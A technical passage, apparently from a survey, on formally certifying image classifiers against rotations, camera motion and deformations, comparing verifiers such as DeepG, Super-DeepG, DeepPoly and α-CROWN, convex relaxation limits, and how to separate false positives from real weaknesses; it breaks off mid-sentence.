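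The second calculation replaces the search for the largest violation. Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal pieces, evaluates the violation at all the midpoints at once, takes the highest value, and adds the most that the violation can rise within half a piece. The result is at least as precise as DeepG's if

N ≥ L · (width of the range) / 2ε

In the MNIST experiments, the largest value of L for any pixel was 29 per radian. For a range of 1 degree and a tolerance of 0.001, about 250 pieces are enough. DeepG's search would need fewer evaluations, because it splits only where the violation may be large, but a GPU can evaluate all 250 pieces at once.

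Cohen and colleagues compared the two programs on the same networks, with settings that make Super-DeepG's correction at least as precise as DeepG's. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, divided into ranges of 1 degree, both certified 98 percent of all test images. DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified the same 65 percent reported earlier for Super-DeepG, but took 2,390 seconds per image. Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds with the same 1,000 samples per range. The earlier figure of 1.9 seconds was for only 10 samples per range.

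The speedup of more than 500 times on MNIST comes from both better formulas and better hardware, so it doesn't show how much time the formulas would save on equal hardware. DeepG cannot use a GPU, and it ran on a slower processor than in its original experiments. The difference still matters in practice, because 40 minutes for one small photograph rules out most large tests. Super-DeepG also worked on a network for TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The network classified 59 percent of the test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in under 4 seconds each.

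The equal grid requires much more computation when a transformation has several parameters. With N pieces per parameter and d parameters, Super-DeepG evaluates N^d cells. At 250 pieces each, two parameters require 62,500 cells per pixel and three require more than 15 million. Cohen and colleagues tested two parameters, with shifts of up to one pixel in each direction. They divided the shifts into small ranges, and the time fell from 461 to 1.3 seconds per image. Both programs certified 98 percent.

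All of these methods depend on a correct value of L. The violation is the line minus the pixel curve, so L has to allow for the slopes of both. Durand and colleagues report that the code for Batten and colleagues' method left out the slope of the line, and that they added it. If L is too small, the correction may be too small as well, and the final line could still cross the pixel curve, making a certificate based on it unsound. Super-DeepG uses the same code to obtain L, so it may have had the same omission. Durand and colleagues do not report whether the fix changes any certificates. It may change few, because interval arithmetic usually overestimates the slope of the pixel curve.

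### Camera motion over flat scenes

A camera on a vehicle also turns sideways, tilts and moves forward. These motions change the perspective in ways that rotating or stretching the image cannot reproduce. Durand and colleagues extend Batten and colleagues' method to these motions for flat scenes such as traffic signs, road markings or runways.

Two pictures of the same flat surface from different positions are related by a homography, a transformation that maps straight lines to straight lines. It computes each coordinate as a fraction:

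u₀ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

v₀ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

The nine numbers depend on the camera's motion, its focal length and the position of the surface. The denominator accounts for depth, which makes distant parts of the surface look smaller. Rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting are the special cases in which the denominator is 1.

When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, for example, the horizontal coordinate is

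u₀ = c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ)

where c is the horizontal centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. An output pixel at the centre takes its value from a point f·tan ψ away. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees moves that point by almost 9 pixels.

The program still samples the pixel curve, fits lines, bounds their largest violation and shifts them. Only the formula for the coordinates and the bound on its slope are new. The slope has no upper limit where the denominator reaches zero, so the method requires a range of angles that excludes this point. In the experiments, the denominator reached zero only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far larger than the small motions the researchers certified.

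Some camera motions produce familiar image transformations. Rolling the camera around its viewing direction produces an exact rotation of the image. For a level camera above flat ground, moving it sideways shears the image, and changing its height stretches the image vertically. Turning, tilting and moving forward require a homography.

Durand and colleagues also made the earlier method faster and tighter. They use two lines for each upper and lower bound, divide the range before starting the search, and process pixels in parallel. They measured the gains on ordinary rotations because the original program cannot handle perspective. For CIFAR-10 rotations over 5 degrees, the time to compute the bounds fell by 89 percent, from 910 to 99 seconds per image, and the enclosed area shrank by 1 percent. Over 20 degrees, the time fell by 40 percent and the area by 7 percent. The additional lines thus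 tighten the bounds more on larger ranges, where the pixel curves bend more, but the gain is modest.

For one MNIST network and motions of up to 5 degrees, the researchers certified 61 percent of the images against rolling, 25 percent against turning and 5 percent against tilting. These rates alone do not establish their conclusion that the network is vulnerable to changes of perspective, because the enclosure still contains images that no camera motion produces. For turning, the rate fell from 76 percent at 1 degree to zero at 10 degrees. Looser bounds, real errors or both could explain the decline.

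The certificates also assume that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view of the surface as the camera moves. The surface need not be flat if the camera only turns on the spot. Turning the camera brings areas into view that were outside the original picture, and the program has to fill them in. For a CIFAR-10 network and turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the certified rate was 34 percent with black filling and 42 percent when the program mirrored the edge of the image. A certificate for one filling method does not cover another, because the method is part of the certified property.

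### Deformations in which every pixel moves separately

In all the transformations so far, a few numbers determine where every pixel takes its value from. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) certifies deformations in which each pixel has its own displacement, as if the image were printed on rubber and then stretched. Such a deformation of an MNIST image has 1,568 parameters, two for each pixel. Dividing the range of every parameter would be impossible, but each pixel's value depends only on its own two.

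In an allowed deformation, no pixel moves further than δ, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in each direction. If γ is zero, the whole image shifts together. If γ is unlimited, each pixel moves independently, which can make the image look ragged even when δ is small.

When γ is unlimited, Ruoss and colleagues can compute the exact interval for each pixel. Within one cell, the interpolated value has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the coordinates. Such a function reaches its maximum and minimum over any region on that region's boundary. If the displacement limit applies to each coordinate separately, the region within each cell is a rectangle, and checking its corners is enough. For greyscale images, the box made of these intervals contains only images that an allowed deformation can produce. For rotation, by contrast, the box is the loosest enclosure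 in common use.

When γ limits how much neighbouring displacements can differ, the box again contains impossible images. Linear bounds on each pixel are not enough to exclude these images, because neighbouring pixels no longer share a parameter. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add the limit to the linear program that computes the margin.

They illustrate this with a small network that has two neighbouring pixels, x₀ and x₁, as its input. The verifier has reduced the margin to at least

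x₁ − x₀ − 0.125

The pixels may move by up to 0.5 in each direction, and their displacements may differ by up to 0.25. The exact intervals are [0, 0.25] for x₀ and [0.25, 0.75] for x₁, so the lowest possible margin is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, and the proof fails.

Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of x₀ and x₁. The linear bounds x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w turn the margin into at least

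0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v

If v and w can vary independently, the minimum margin is again −0.125, at w = −0.5 and v = 0.5. But these displacements differ by 1, four times the limit. Once the linear program includes the limit, the worst case is w = −0.5 and v = −0.25, where the margin is 0.0625, so the proof succeeds.

The effect on real networks can be large. For one MNIST network and displacements of up to 0.4 pixels, DeepPoly certified 6 percent of the images with γ unlimited, 40 percent with γ = 0.1 and 77 percent with γ = 0.001. A smaller γ also allows fewer deformations, which makes the property easier to satisfy, so these rates do not measure tightness alone. The linear programs also take time. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, setting γ to 0.1 raised DeepPoly's certification rate from 72 to 76 percent but increased its average time per image from 77 to 394 seconds.

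The method cannot replace DeepG for rotations. A 2-degree rotation moves the corner of an MNIST image by about two thirds of a pixel. With displacements of up to 0.5 pixels, the same MNIST network had a certified rate of only 35 percent, even at γ = 0.001. Ruoss and colleagues recommend the specialised methods if rotation is the only concern.

Their results with γ unlimited also isolate the second source of false positives. DeepPoly certified 6 percent of the images for one MNIST network, while a verifier that represents the network exactly certified 89 percent with the same box, so at least 83 percent of the images were false positives for DeepPoly. These false positives came entirely from loose bounds inside the network, because the box contained only images that an allowed deformation can produce.

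## Carrying the bounds through the network's layers

Even with an exact input enclosure, looseness builds up inside the network as a verifier bounds one layer after another.

A typical layer has two steps. The affine step computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to each. The activation step applies a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, to each sum separately. A neuron is one such sum together with its ReLU.

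A toy network with two neurons is enough to show how verifiers handle both steps and where they lose precision. Its only input is z, which can take any value from −1 to 1, much like a rescaled rotation angle. Its margin is

m = 0.1 + ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z)

For z below −0.5, both ReLUs are zero and the margin is 0.1. Between −0.5 and 0, only the first ReLU grows, and the margin rises to 0.6. Above 0, both grow at the same rate, so the margin stays at 0.6. The smallest margin is 0.1, so the network is robust. If a verifier computes a negative lower bound, that is a false positive, and the error must come from bounding the layers because the range of z is exact.

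### Bounding the two steps

Interval arithmetic bounds a weighted sum by taking the worst end of each interval. It uses the lower end where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. If the previous layer's intervals have centres c and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and constants b, the new intervals have

centres W·c + b and half-widths |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Two terms that always cancel in reality therefore still add to the width.

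Linear bounds avoid this loss at the affine step because a weighted sum of linear expressions is itself linear. A verifier that keeps linear bounds has to approximate only the ReLUs.

For a ReLU whose input s lies between l and u, there are three cases. If l is at least 0, the output equals s. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is undecided, and its graph has a corner that no single line can follow. The common relaxations bound it as follows, with λ = u / (u − l):

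| Relaxation | Lower bound on ReLU(s) | Upper bound on ReLU(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | u |
| Zonotopes | λs | λ(s − l) |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | either 0 or s | λ(s − l) |
| Triangle | both 0 and s | λ(s − l) |

The sloping upper bound is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on this range.

Gehr and colleagues brought zonotopes into network verification in 2018 with the program AI2. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The version in the table bounds an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines and adds one new unknown to cover the strip between them.

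DeepPoly and CROWN are mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, and they allow the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. Their usual rule picks the lower line that leaves the smaller area between the two, using s if u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise. Any lower line αs with α between 0 and 1 would also be sound, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out.

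The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) calls it the strongest convex description of a ReLU for a verifier that knows only l and u. The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, so doubling both l and u makes it four times as large. A loose input enclosure widens the ranges between l and u, which leaves more ReLUs undecided and enlarges the triangle of each one.

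To bound the margin from below, DeepPoly and CROWN start at the output and work backwards. They replace each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. They then write the ReLU's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat both steps until only the network's inputs remain. For a rotation, one more step replaces each pixel with its linear bound in the angle. The result is linear in the angle, so its smallest value lies at one end of the angle range.

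This procedure needs no general-purpose solver. Under mild conditions, it gives the same bound as a linear program with the same lines, according to Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. But the verifier must first find l and u for every neuron. This takes a backward pass from each layer, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. The triangle relaxation has two lower lines per ReLU and normally requires a linear program.

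### Four bounds on the toy margin

Let p = ReLU(z + 0.5) and q = ReLU(z), so that m = 0.1 + p − q. The first ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and the second's from −1 to 1, so both are undecided.

With intervals, p lies in [0, 1.5] and q in [0, 1]. The smallest p and the largest q give

m ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9

This combination would require z to be at most −0.5 and equal to 1 at the same time.

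DeepPoly needs an upper line for q, because q has a negative weight. With l = −1 and u = 1, that line is 0.5z + 0.5. For p it needs a lower line, and since 1.5 is greater than 0.5, the area rule selects z + 0.5. Then

m ≥ 0.1 + (z + 0.5) − (0.5z + 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.5z

which is −0.4 at z = −1. At that point the lower line allows p to be −0.5, although a ReLU is never negative.

With zonotopes, the lower line for p is 0.75z + 0.375, with slope 1.5/2 = 0.75. The margin is then at least 0.25z − 0.025, which is −0.275 at z = −1. Zonotopes do better than DeepPoly here, although Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that using lines that are not parallel can improve results. DeepPoly minimises the area for each neuron separately, which may not give the best margin.

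The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines for p, which gives two bounds:

m ≥ −0.4 − 0.5z and m ≥ 0.1 + 0.5z

The first falls as z increases and the second rises. They cross at z = −0.5, where both equal −0.15, so the triangle relaxation proves only that the margin is at least −0.15.

A single lower line can give the same result if its slope suits the margin. With the line 0.5·(z + 0.5) for p, the terms in z cancel and the bound is −0.15 everywhere, the highest any slope gives in the toy network. α-CROWN, the basis of the program that won the yearly verification competition from 2021 to 2025, searches for such slopes by gradient descent.

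### Two neurons that share an input

The value −0.15 comes from the point z = −0.5, p = 0, q = 0.25. The true values of p and q at z = −0.5 are both 0, but q = 0.25 lies on the upper line for q, so both triangles allow the point.

The relaxation lacks a relation between the two neurons. Since z + 0.5 is always greater than z, q can never exceed p. Adding the inequality q ≤ p to the linear program gives m ≥ 0.1, the exact answer. None of the four relaxations includes this inequality, because each bounds p and q separately in terms of z.

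The convex hull of the values that z, p and q take together includes this relation. As z goes from −1 to 1, the point (z, p, q) follows three straight segments with the corners

(−1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 1)

The convex hull is the tetrahedron with these four corners. A linear function on a tetrahedron is smallest at a corner, and the margins at the corners are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) derives exact hulls of this kind for one or two ReLUs that share an input.

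A different way of wiring the network also removes the false positive. A construction by Baader and colleagues for step-shaped functions gives

m = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(z + 0.5))

which equals the original margin for every z. The inner ReLU lies in [0, 1.5], so the input of the outer one lies in [−1, 0.5] and its output in [0, 0.5]. Plain interval arithmetic then gives the exact range of the margin, 0.1 to 0.6. The same method gave −0.9 for the first version. A false positive can therefore depend on the weights that happen to implement a function, which gives training a way to reduce it. Without rewiring, dividing the range at z = 0 also leads to a proof.

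### The barrier for relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues investigated how good a verifier can be if it relaxes each activation separately. They assume that the set of inputs is convex and that the verifier has an interval for each activation's input. The verifier replaces the activation with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on that interval. For ReLU networks, the best relaxation of this kind is the triangle, so no such verifier can obtain a higher bound than the triangle relaxation does with the tightest intervals that the same method can compute.

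Many verifiers use the dual problem instead. They penalize every violation of the network's equations and look for the penalties that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from this method is the same as the triangle's, even when the method starts from the exact equations. The theorem requires activations that do not interact within a layer, such as ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, or max pooling (which keeps the largest value in a window) with windows that do not overlap.

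The theorems identify this barrier but do not show how far it is from the exact answer. To measure that gap, the researchers solved the triangle relaxation exactly, using linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives percentages of all MNIST test images under pixel noise, for three networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver was limited to an hour per problem. The last column gives the percentage of images that were classified correctly and for which an attack found no error.

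| Training, and noise radius | Fast dual method | Triangle relaxation | Exact solver | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24 | 34 | 51 | 80 |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 29 | 38 | 66 | 84 |
| With a relaxation, 0.1 | 82 | 83 | 86 | 87 |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best single-neuron relaxation produced false positives on at least 27 percent of the images, because the exact solver proved that many more images robust. The true share may be higher because the solver often ran out of time. For the network trained with a relaxation, the barrier lowered the certified share by only about 3 percentage points, so its effect depends heavily on the network.

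A verifier can get past the barrier by dropping one of the assumptions. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but relates the neuron's output to its individual inputs and not only to their weighted sum. The paper's fast algorithm obtains tighter bounds than any method limited by the barrier can.

The maximum of two numbers shows the difference. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, write it as

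max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both numbers between 0 and 1. The triangle's upper line for the ReLU is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so the upper bound on the maximum is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 1.5. The true limit is 1. If the verifier also relates the ReLU to x₂, it can use the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and the bound becomes exactly 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network, no matter how it is wired, can compute the maximum of two numbers so that the triangle relaxation is exact on every box of inputs. In the toy network, the tighter treatment of single neurons would change nothing, because each ReLU has only one input and the triangle already captures the whole relation between input and output.

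### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

Intervals have a stricter limit. Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, and suppose that a network should give a negative output near the outer two and a positive output near the middle one. The function 1 − |x| does this, and a network can compute it as

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For inputs up to r away from 0, the smallest output is 1 − r, so the network is robust for every r below 1. Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal r at once and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so the proof fails for r ≥ 0.5.

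Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no other ReLU network solves this problem completely, whatever its size or shape. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the sign changes. Their main theorem is that if a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, there is a box strictly inside the region spanned by those inputs for which the range computed by interval arithmetic includes that output. The computed range therefore includes 0 for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic cannot prove that the output is positive there.

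The impossibility result concerns proofs at every radius up to half the distance between the points, and does not rule out a proof at one smaller radius. Earlier work had shown that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within that error. The two results are compatible because the margin shrinks to zero near the boundary between classes, where even a small error matters.

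Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at smaller radii for networks with one hidden layer. They consider points spaced two apart whose labels alternate between 1 and −1, and require the network to output exactly the label at each point. For any radius α between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic cannot prove any such network robust at that radius on all the points if there are 2/α + 5 or more of them, with 2/α rounded up. Yet a network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius below 1 for any number of these points. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are already too many, so interval arithmetic gives a false positive on at least one of them for every such robust network.

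Linear bounds do not have this limit. On the range from −r to r, the upper lines for the two ReLUs in 1 − |x| are 0.5x + 0.5r and −0.5x + 0.5r. Their sum is r, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − r, which is the true minimum. Baader and colleagues prove more generally that every convex, piecewise linear function of one variable can be encoded as a network for which DeepPoly's relaxation, with its lower line fixed at 0, gives exact bounds. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, even with a single hidden layer.

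These positive results do not apply directly to rotations, even though a rotation has only one parameter. They allow the network to be built for one particular function of one variable, whereas an image classifier receives hundreds of pixels and must use the same weights for every image.

### Treating several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once, such as q ≤ p in the toy network. The most precise such relaxation encloses each layer in the convex hull of all the combinations of input and output values the layer can produce. This is exact for a network with one hidden layer, by the argument used for the tetrahedron, but errors can return with a second hidden layer.

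Mao and colleagues demonstrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) leads to the hidden values (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) leads to (0, 2). The average of these hidden values, (1, 1), lies in the convex hull, but no input produces it. At (1, 1) the output would be 0, while the true minimum is 1. A verifier that moves from layer to layer with convex sets cannot exclude this point, so its lower bound is at most 0. The average of two rotated 3s caused the same problem, but here the impossible average arises inside the network.

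The researchers can make the error as large as they like by scaling up the weights after such a point in the network. Their theorem applies to any input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point. For every number T, there is a ReLU network for which even the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum.

The limit remains even if, as in the second theorem, a relaxation can form convex hulls over any fixed fraction of the network's layers short of all of them. The researchers insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two critical parts of the network are too far apart to fall within one hull. The error can again be arbitrarily large, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues have computer-checked proofs of all their theorems.

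These theorems show that for any given relaxation, there is some network on which it fails. Ordinary image classifiers may be affected far less. The researchers also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on a given polytope. However, their construction adds layers that clip the output to its exact minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing the bounds that the verifier was meant to find.

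### Tighter propagation in 2026

Three methods from 2026 each target a different part of the loss. Researchers tested them on pixel noise or noise with a limited total size, but not on rotations.

The first method, by Kern and colleagues, deals with activations other than the ReLU. Slopes are easy to tune for a ReLU because every lower line αs with α between 0 and 1 is sound. For a smooth, curved activation such as GELU, common in language and vision models, changing the slope can make a line cross the curve. Kern and colleagues fix a slope k and compute the smallest offset that makes the line a sound upper bound on the activation f:

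offset = the largest value of f(s) − k·s for s between l and u

The minimum gives the lower line in the same way. DeepG shifts its lines around a pixel curve similarly. Since every slope now has a sound line, gradient descent can search for the slopes that give the best bound on the network's output. If an activation has no simple formula for the offset, the program uses the activation's maximum steepness to enclose its curve between two piecewise linear functions. It does this once, before the search, and then computes every offset from those functions.

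The method's gain over existing tools depends on how well they already handle the activation. On an MNIST network with the activation s·tanh(s), the method certified 86 of 100 images, compared with 11 for the best earlier method and 9 for α-CROWN. An attack found no counterexample for 95. With GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation, the method certified 75 images and α-CROWN certified 70. With sigmoid, a version of the method that computes the offsets exactly certified 33, the same number as α-CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network with s·tanh(s), no method certified any images, although the attack failed on 56.

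*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds joint inequalities for only a few neurons. Its program scores the undecided neurons with a rule adapted from rules for choosing where to split a verification problem, then selects two or three neurons from the layer with the highest total score. It bounds sums and differences of their ReLU outputs, each adjusted by a multiple of the ReLU's input. The toy network's missing inequality, which bounds the difference between p and q, is of this type. To tighten each new inequality, the program checks every combination of active and inactive ReLUs among the selected neurons and keeps the weakest bound. A linear program then combines the new inequalities with the ordinary ones.

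The group must be small because d neurons give 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations to bound, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. In a small example network, eight joint inequalities for two neurons raised DeepPoly's lower bound from −0.15 to 0.1, which proved the property.

The researchers built the method into the verifier Marabou and ran it on 344 robustness problems for MNIST networks, with almost four hours for each. Marabou solved 301 problems with the partial method and 202 with DeepPoly alone. With joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because computing them took up so much of the time. A problem counts as solved if Marabou finds either a proof or a counterexample, and Marabou continues by splitting the problem after computing the initial bounds. The figures therefore show how much better initial bounds help a complete verifier, not the certified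 rate of the relaxation alone.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, by Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), addresses the set on which the linear bounds must hold. The toy network's two ReLUs take the inputs z + 0.5 and z, so the possible input pairs form a diagonal line segment. α-CROWN constructs its bounds for the whole rectangle around that segment, including the corner where the first input is −0.5 and the second is 1. At that corner p − q would be −1, but on the segment it is never below 0, so a linear bound that needs to hold only on the segment could prove the property.

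Chiu and colleagues call this kind of loss geometric. They reduce it by keeping the exact image of the previous layer's enclosure under the affine step, in addition to the intervals. Finding the best linear bound on such a set leads to a semidefinite program, which is tight but takes too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. They therefore replace the program's central condition with a stricter one that is much easier to check and can be processed quickly on a GPU. The resulting bounds are still sound but somewhat looser.

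Their tests limit the Euclidean size of the noise, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The possible images then form a ball, which a box encloses only loosely. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certified and the percentage for which an attack found no error.

| Network and noise size | α-CROWN | Earlier semidefinite method | Affine images | No error found |
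|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 98 |
| MNIST, trained on attacked images, 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images, 0.125 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 63.5 |

The earlier semidefinite method encloses each layer in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. This ellipsoid fits the set badly when the weights stretch it in a slanted direction. On the second network, the new method was also faster, taking 4.4 seconds per image instead of 7.8. On the CIFAR-10 network it took three times as long, about 25 seconds. When Chiu and colleagues added branch and bound, the rates rose to 86.5, 96.5 and 49 percent.

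In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that takes less computation than a full semidefinite relaxation. The full relaxation imposes one condition on a large matrix that relates all the neurons, whereas their method imposes small conditions on selected pairs. It also saves time by using the tighter relaxations only for the wrong classes that a faster one could not rule out.

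## Telling a false positive from a real weakness

A certified rate does not show why the remaining images could not be certified. With DeepG, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8 percent of the correctly classified images both for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees and for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees. Later work proved the network robust on all 12 of the remaining MNIST images, so those failures were false positives. Of the nine remaining CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassifies eight at some allowed angle.

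### What to do when a proof fails

A user whose certifier fails on an image can take three steps:

1. Apply the transformation itself at many parameter values in the range, and run the network on each resulting image. If the network misclassifies one, the weakness is real, and anyone can reproduce it from the parameter value.
2. If the search finds nothing, attempt the proof again with a tighter method, such as narrower pieces of the range, a closer input enclosure or a more precise verifier. If this proof succeeds, the first failure was a false positive.
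3. If neither step settles the question, report the image as undecided and state how thorough the search was.

The search comes first because it is fast and because finding a real failure makes further attempts at a proof pointless. A GPU can classify a batch of small images in a fraction of a second, whereas DeepG took about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 image in tests by Cohen and colleagues. If the certifier divided the range into pieces, the search can skip those that are already certified.

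An undecided result still bounds the true smallest margin. Suppose the certifier's lower bound is −1 and the smallest margin found by search is 2. The true smallest margin then lies between −1 and 2. More searching can only lower the upper bound, and a tighter certification method can raise the lower bound. The result stays undecided until the lower bound rises above zero or the upper bound falls below zero.

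### Searching one parameter and searching several

A search over a single parameter can be thorough. Testing every tenth of a degree from −30 to 30 degrees takes only 601 images, and it can miss a failure only if the network is wrong over a range of angles narrower than 0.1 degrees.

The same number of samples covers the possible settings much less thoroughly when a transformation has several parameters. Suppose the network fails in a region that spans a tenth of each parameter's range, and an attack tries 100 random parameter settings. With one parameter, the region makes up 10 percent of the settings, and the chance that all 100 samples miss it is less than 3 in 100,000. With two parameters, the region makes up 1 percent of the settings, and the chance is 37 percent. With four, it makes up 0.01 percent, and the chance is 99 percent.

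An even grid has the same difficulty. With 250,000 images, it can cover a 40-degree range of rotations in steps of 0.00016 degrees. If the grid has to cover four parameters, the same number of images allows only about 22 values of each, or one angle every 2 degrees.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares random and grid searches for failures in a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transformations were rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling of up to 10 percent. For rotation alone, and for shifts alone, both searches left the same share of images without a known failure. With shifts and scaling combined, which gives three parameters, that share was 60 percent for random sampling and 57 percent for the grid. With rotation added as a fourth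 parameter, the figures were 49 and 46 percent. Random sampling therefore missed real failures on at least 3 percent of the images in both combinations, and the grid may have missed some too.

A search can prove robustness if there is a known limit on how fast the margin can change. DeepG applies the same Lipschitz argument to a pixel curve. If the margin changes by at most 10 per degree and the program tests every tenth of a degree, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a tested one, so the margin can fall at most 0.5 below the nearest tested value. A smallest tested margin of 2 therefore proves the network robust, but 0.3 is inconclusive and a finer grid is needed.

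Here, however, the limit has to cover the whole network. Wang and colleagues note that computing a network's smallest valid Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. A constant that is easier to compute may be far too large, which would require an impractically fine grid.

Their program, GeoRobust, does not need a known constant because it uses a search method called DIRECT. It divides the range into three parts, computes the margin at the centre of each, and keeps dividing the parts most likely to contain the smallest margin. These are parts where the margin at the centre is already low, or large parts, where the margin can fall further away from the centre. If the margin is continuous, GeoRobust eventually comes as close to the smallest margin as the user wants. But the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows quickly with the number of parameters. Halving the guaranteed error takes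 about twice as many rounds for one parameter and 16 times as many for four.

GeoRobust also estimates how low the margin could fall between the tested points, based on the steepest slope measured so far. An image counts as verified if this estimate stays above zero. This is weaker than a certificate from a sound certifier, because the margin may be steeper somewhere GeoRobust has not tested. In five one-parameter tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust verified the same share of images that a grid search failed to break. The agreement is good evidence for both searches, but both rely on sampling.

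With four parameters, more images were left undecided. For 18 ImageNet classifiers, between 2 and 23 percent of the images were not verified as robust, even though the search found no transformation that caused an error. The search still exposed large weaknesses. ResNet34's accuracy fell from 64 percent on the original images to 11 percent under the worst combinations of rotation, shift and scaling that GeoRobust found. These failures occur on actual transformed images, so a tighter certifier could not remove them.

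Many attacks that use pixel noise follow the gradient, changing the input step by step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. This works poorly for rotation because the margin can have many dips as the angle changes, and the attack stops at the bottom of a nearby one even if another is lower. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested a system that finds the corners of a runway in an image and computes the aircraft's position from them, counting an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. A gradient attack often did worse than random sampling.

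The gradient attack needs a differentiable position solver, so the researchers replaced the usual one. The two solvers had similar median errors, 6.8 and 5.9 percent, so the researchers attribute the attack's poor results to the many dips and peaks. However, the replacement was much less accurate on some images, which may also have contributed.

Theau and Ducoffe recommend running a search like GeoRobust's before formal verification. In their tests, the search narrowed the candidates for the worst case to less than 20 percent of the parameter range within ten rounds. This helps decide where to search next but doesn't prove the rest of the range safe, so a certificate still has to cover all of it. The search algorithm, DIRECT, only postpones the other parts and returns to them if the search continues.

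### Bracketing the false-positive rate

Over a set of test images, a tighter certifier and an attack together give limits on the number of false positives. Suppose that, of the correctly classified images, a loose method certifies I percent, a tighter method certifies T percent, and an attack breaks A percent. If the tighter method is sound, the network is robust on at least T percent of the images. It is robust on at most 100 − A percent, because it fails on the images that the attack broke. The loose method's false positives are the robust images that it did not certify, so

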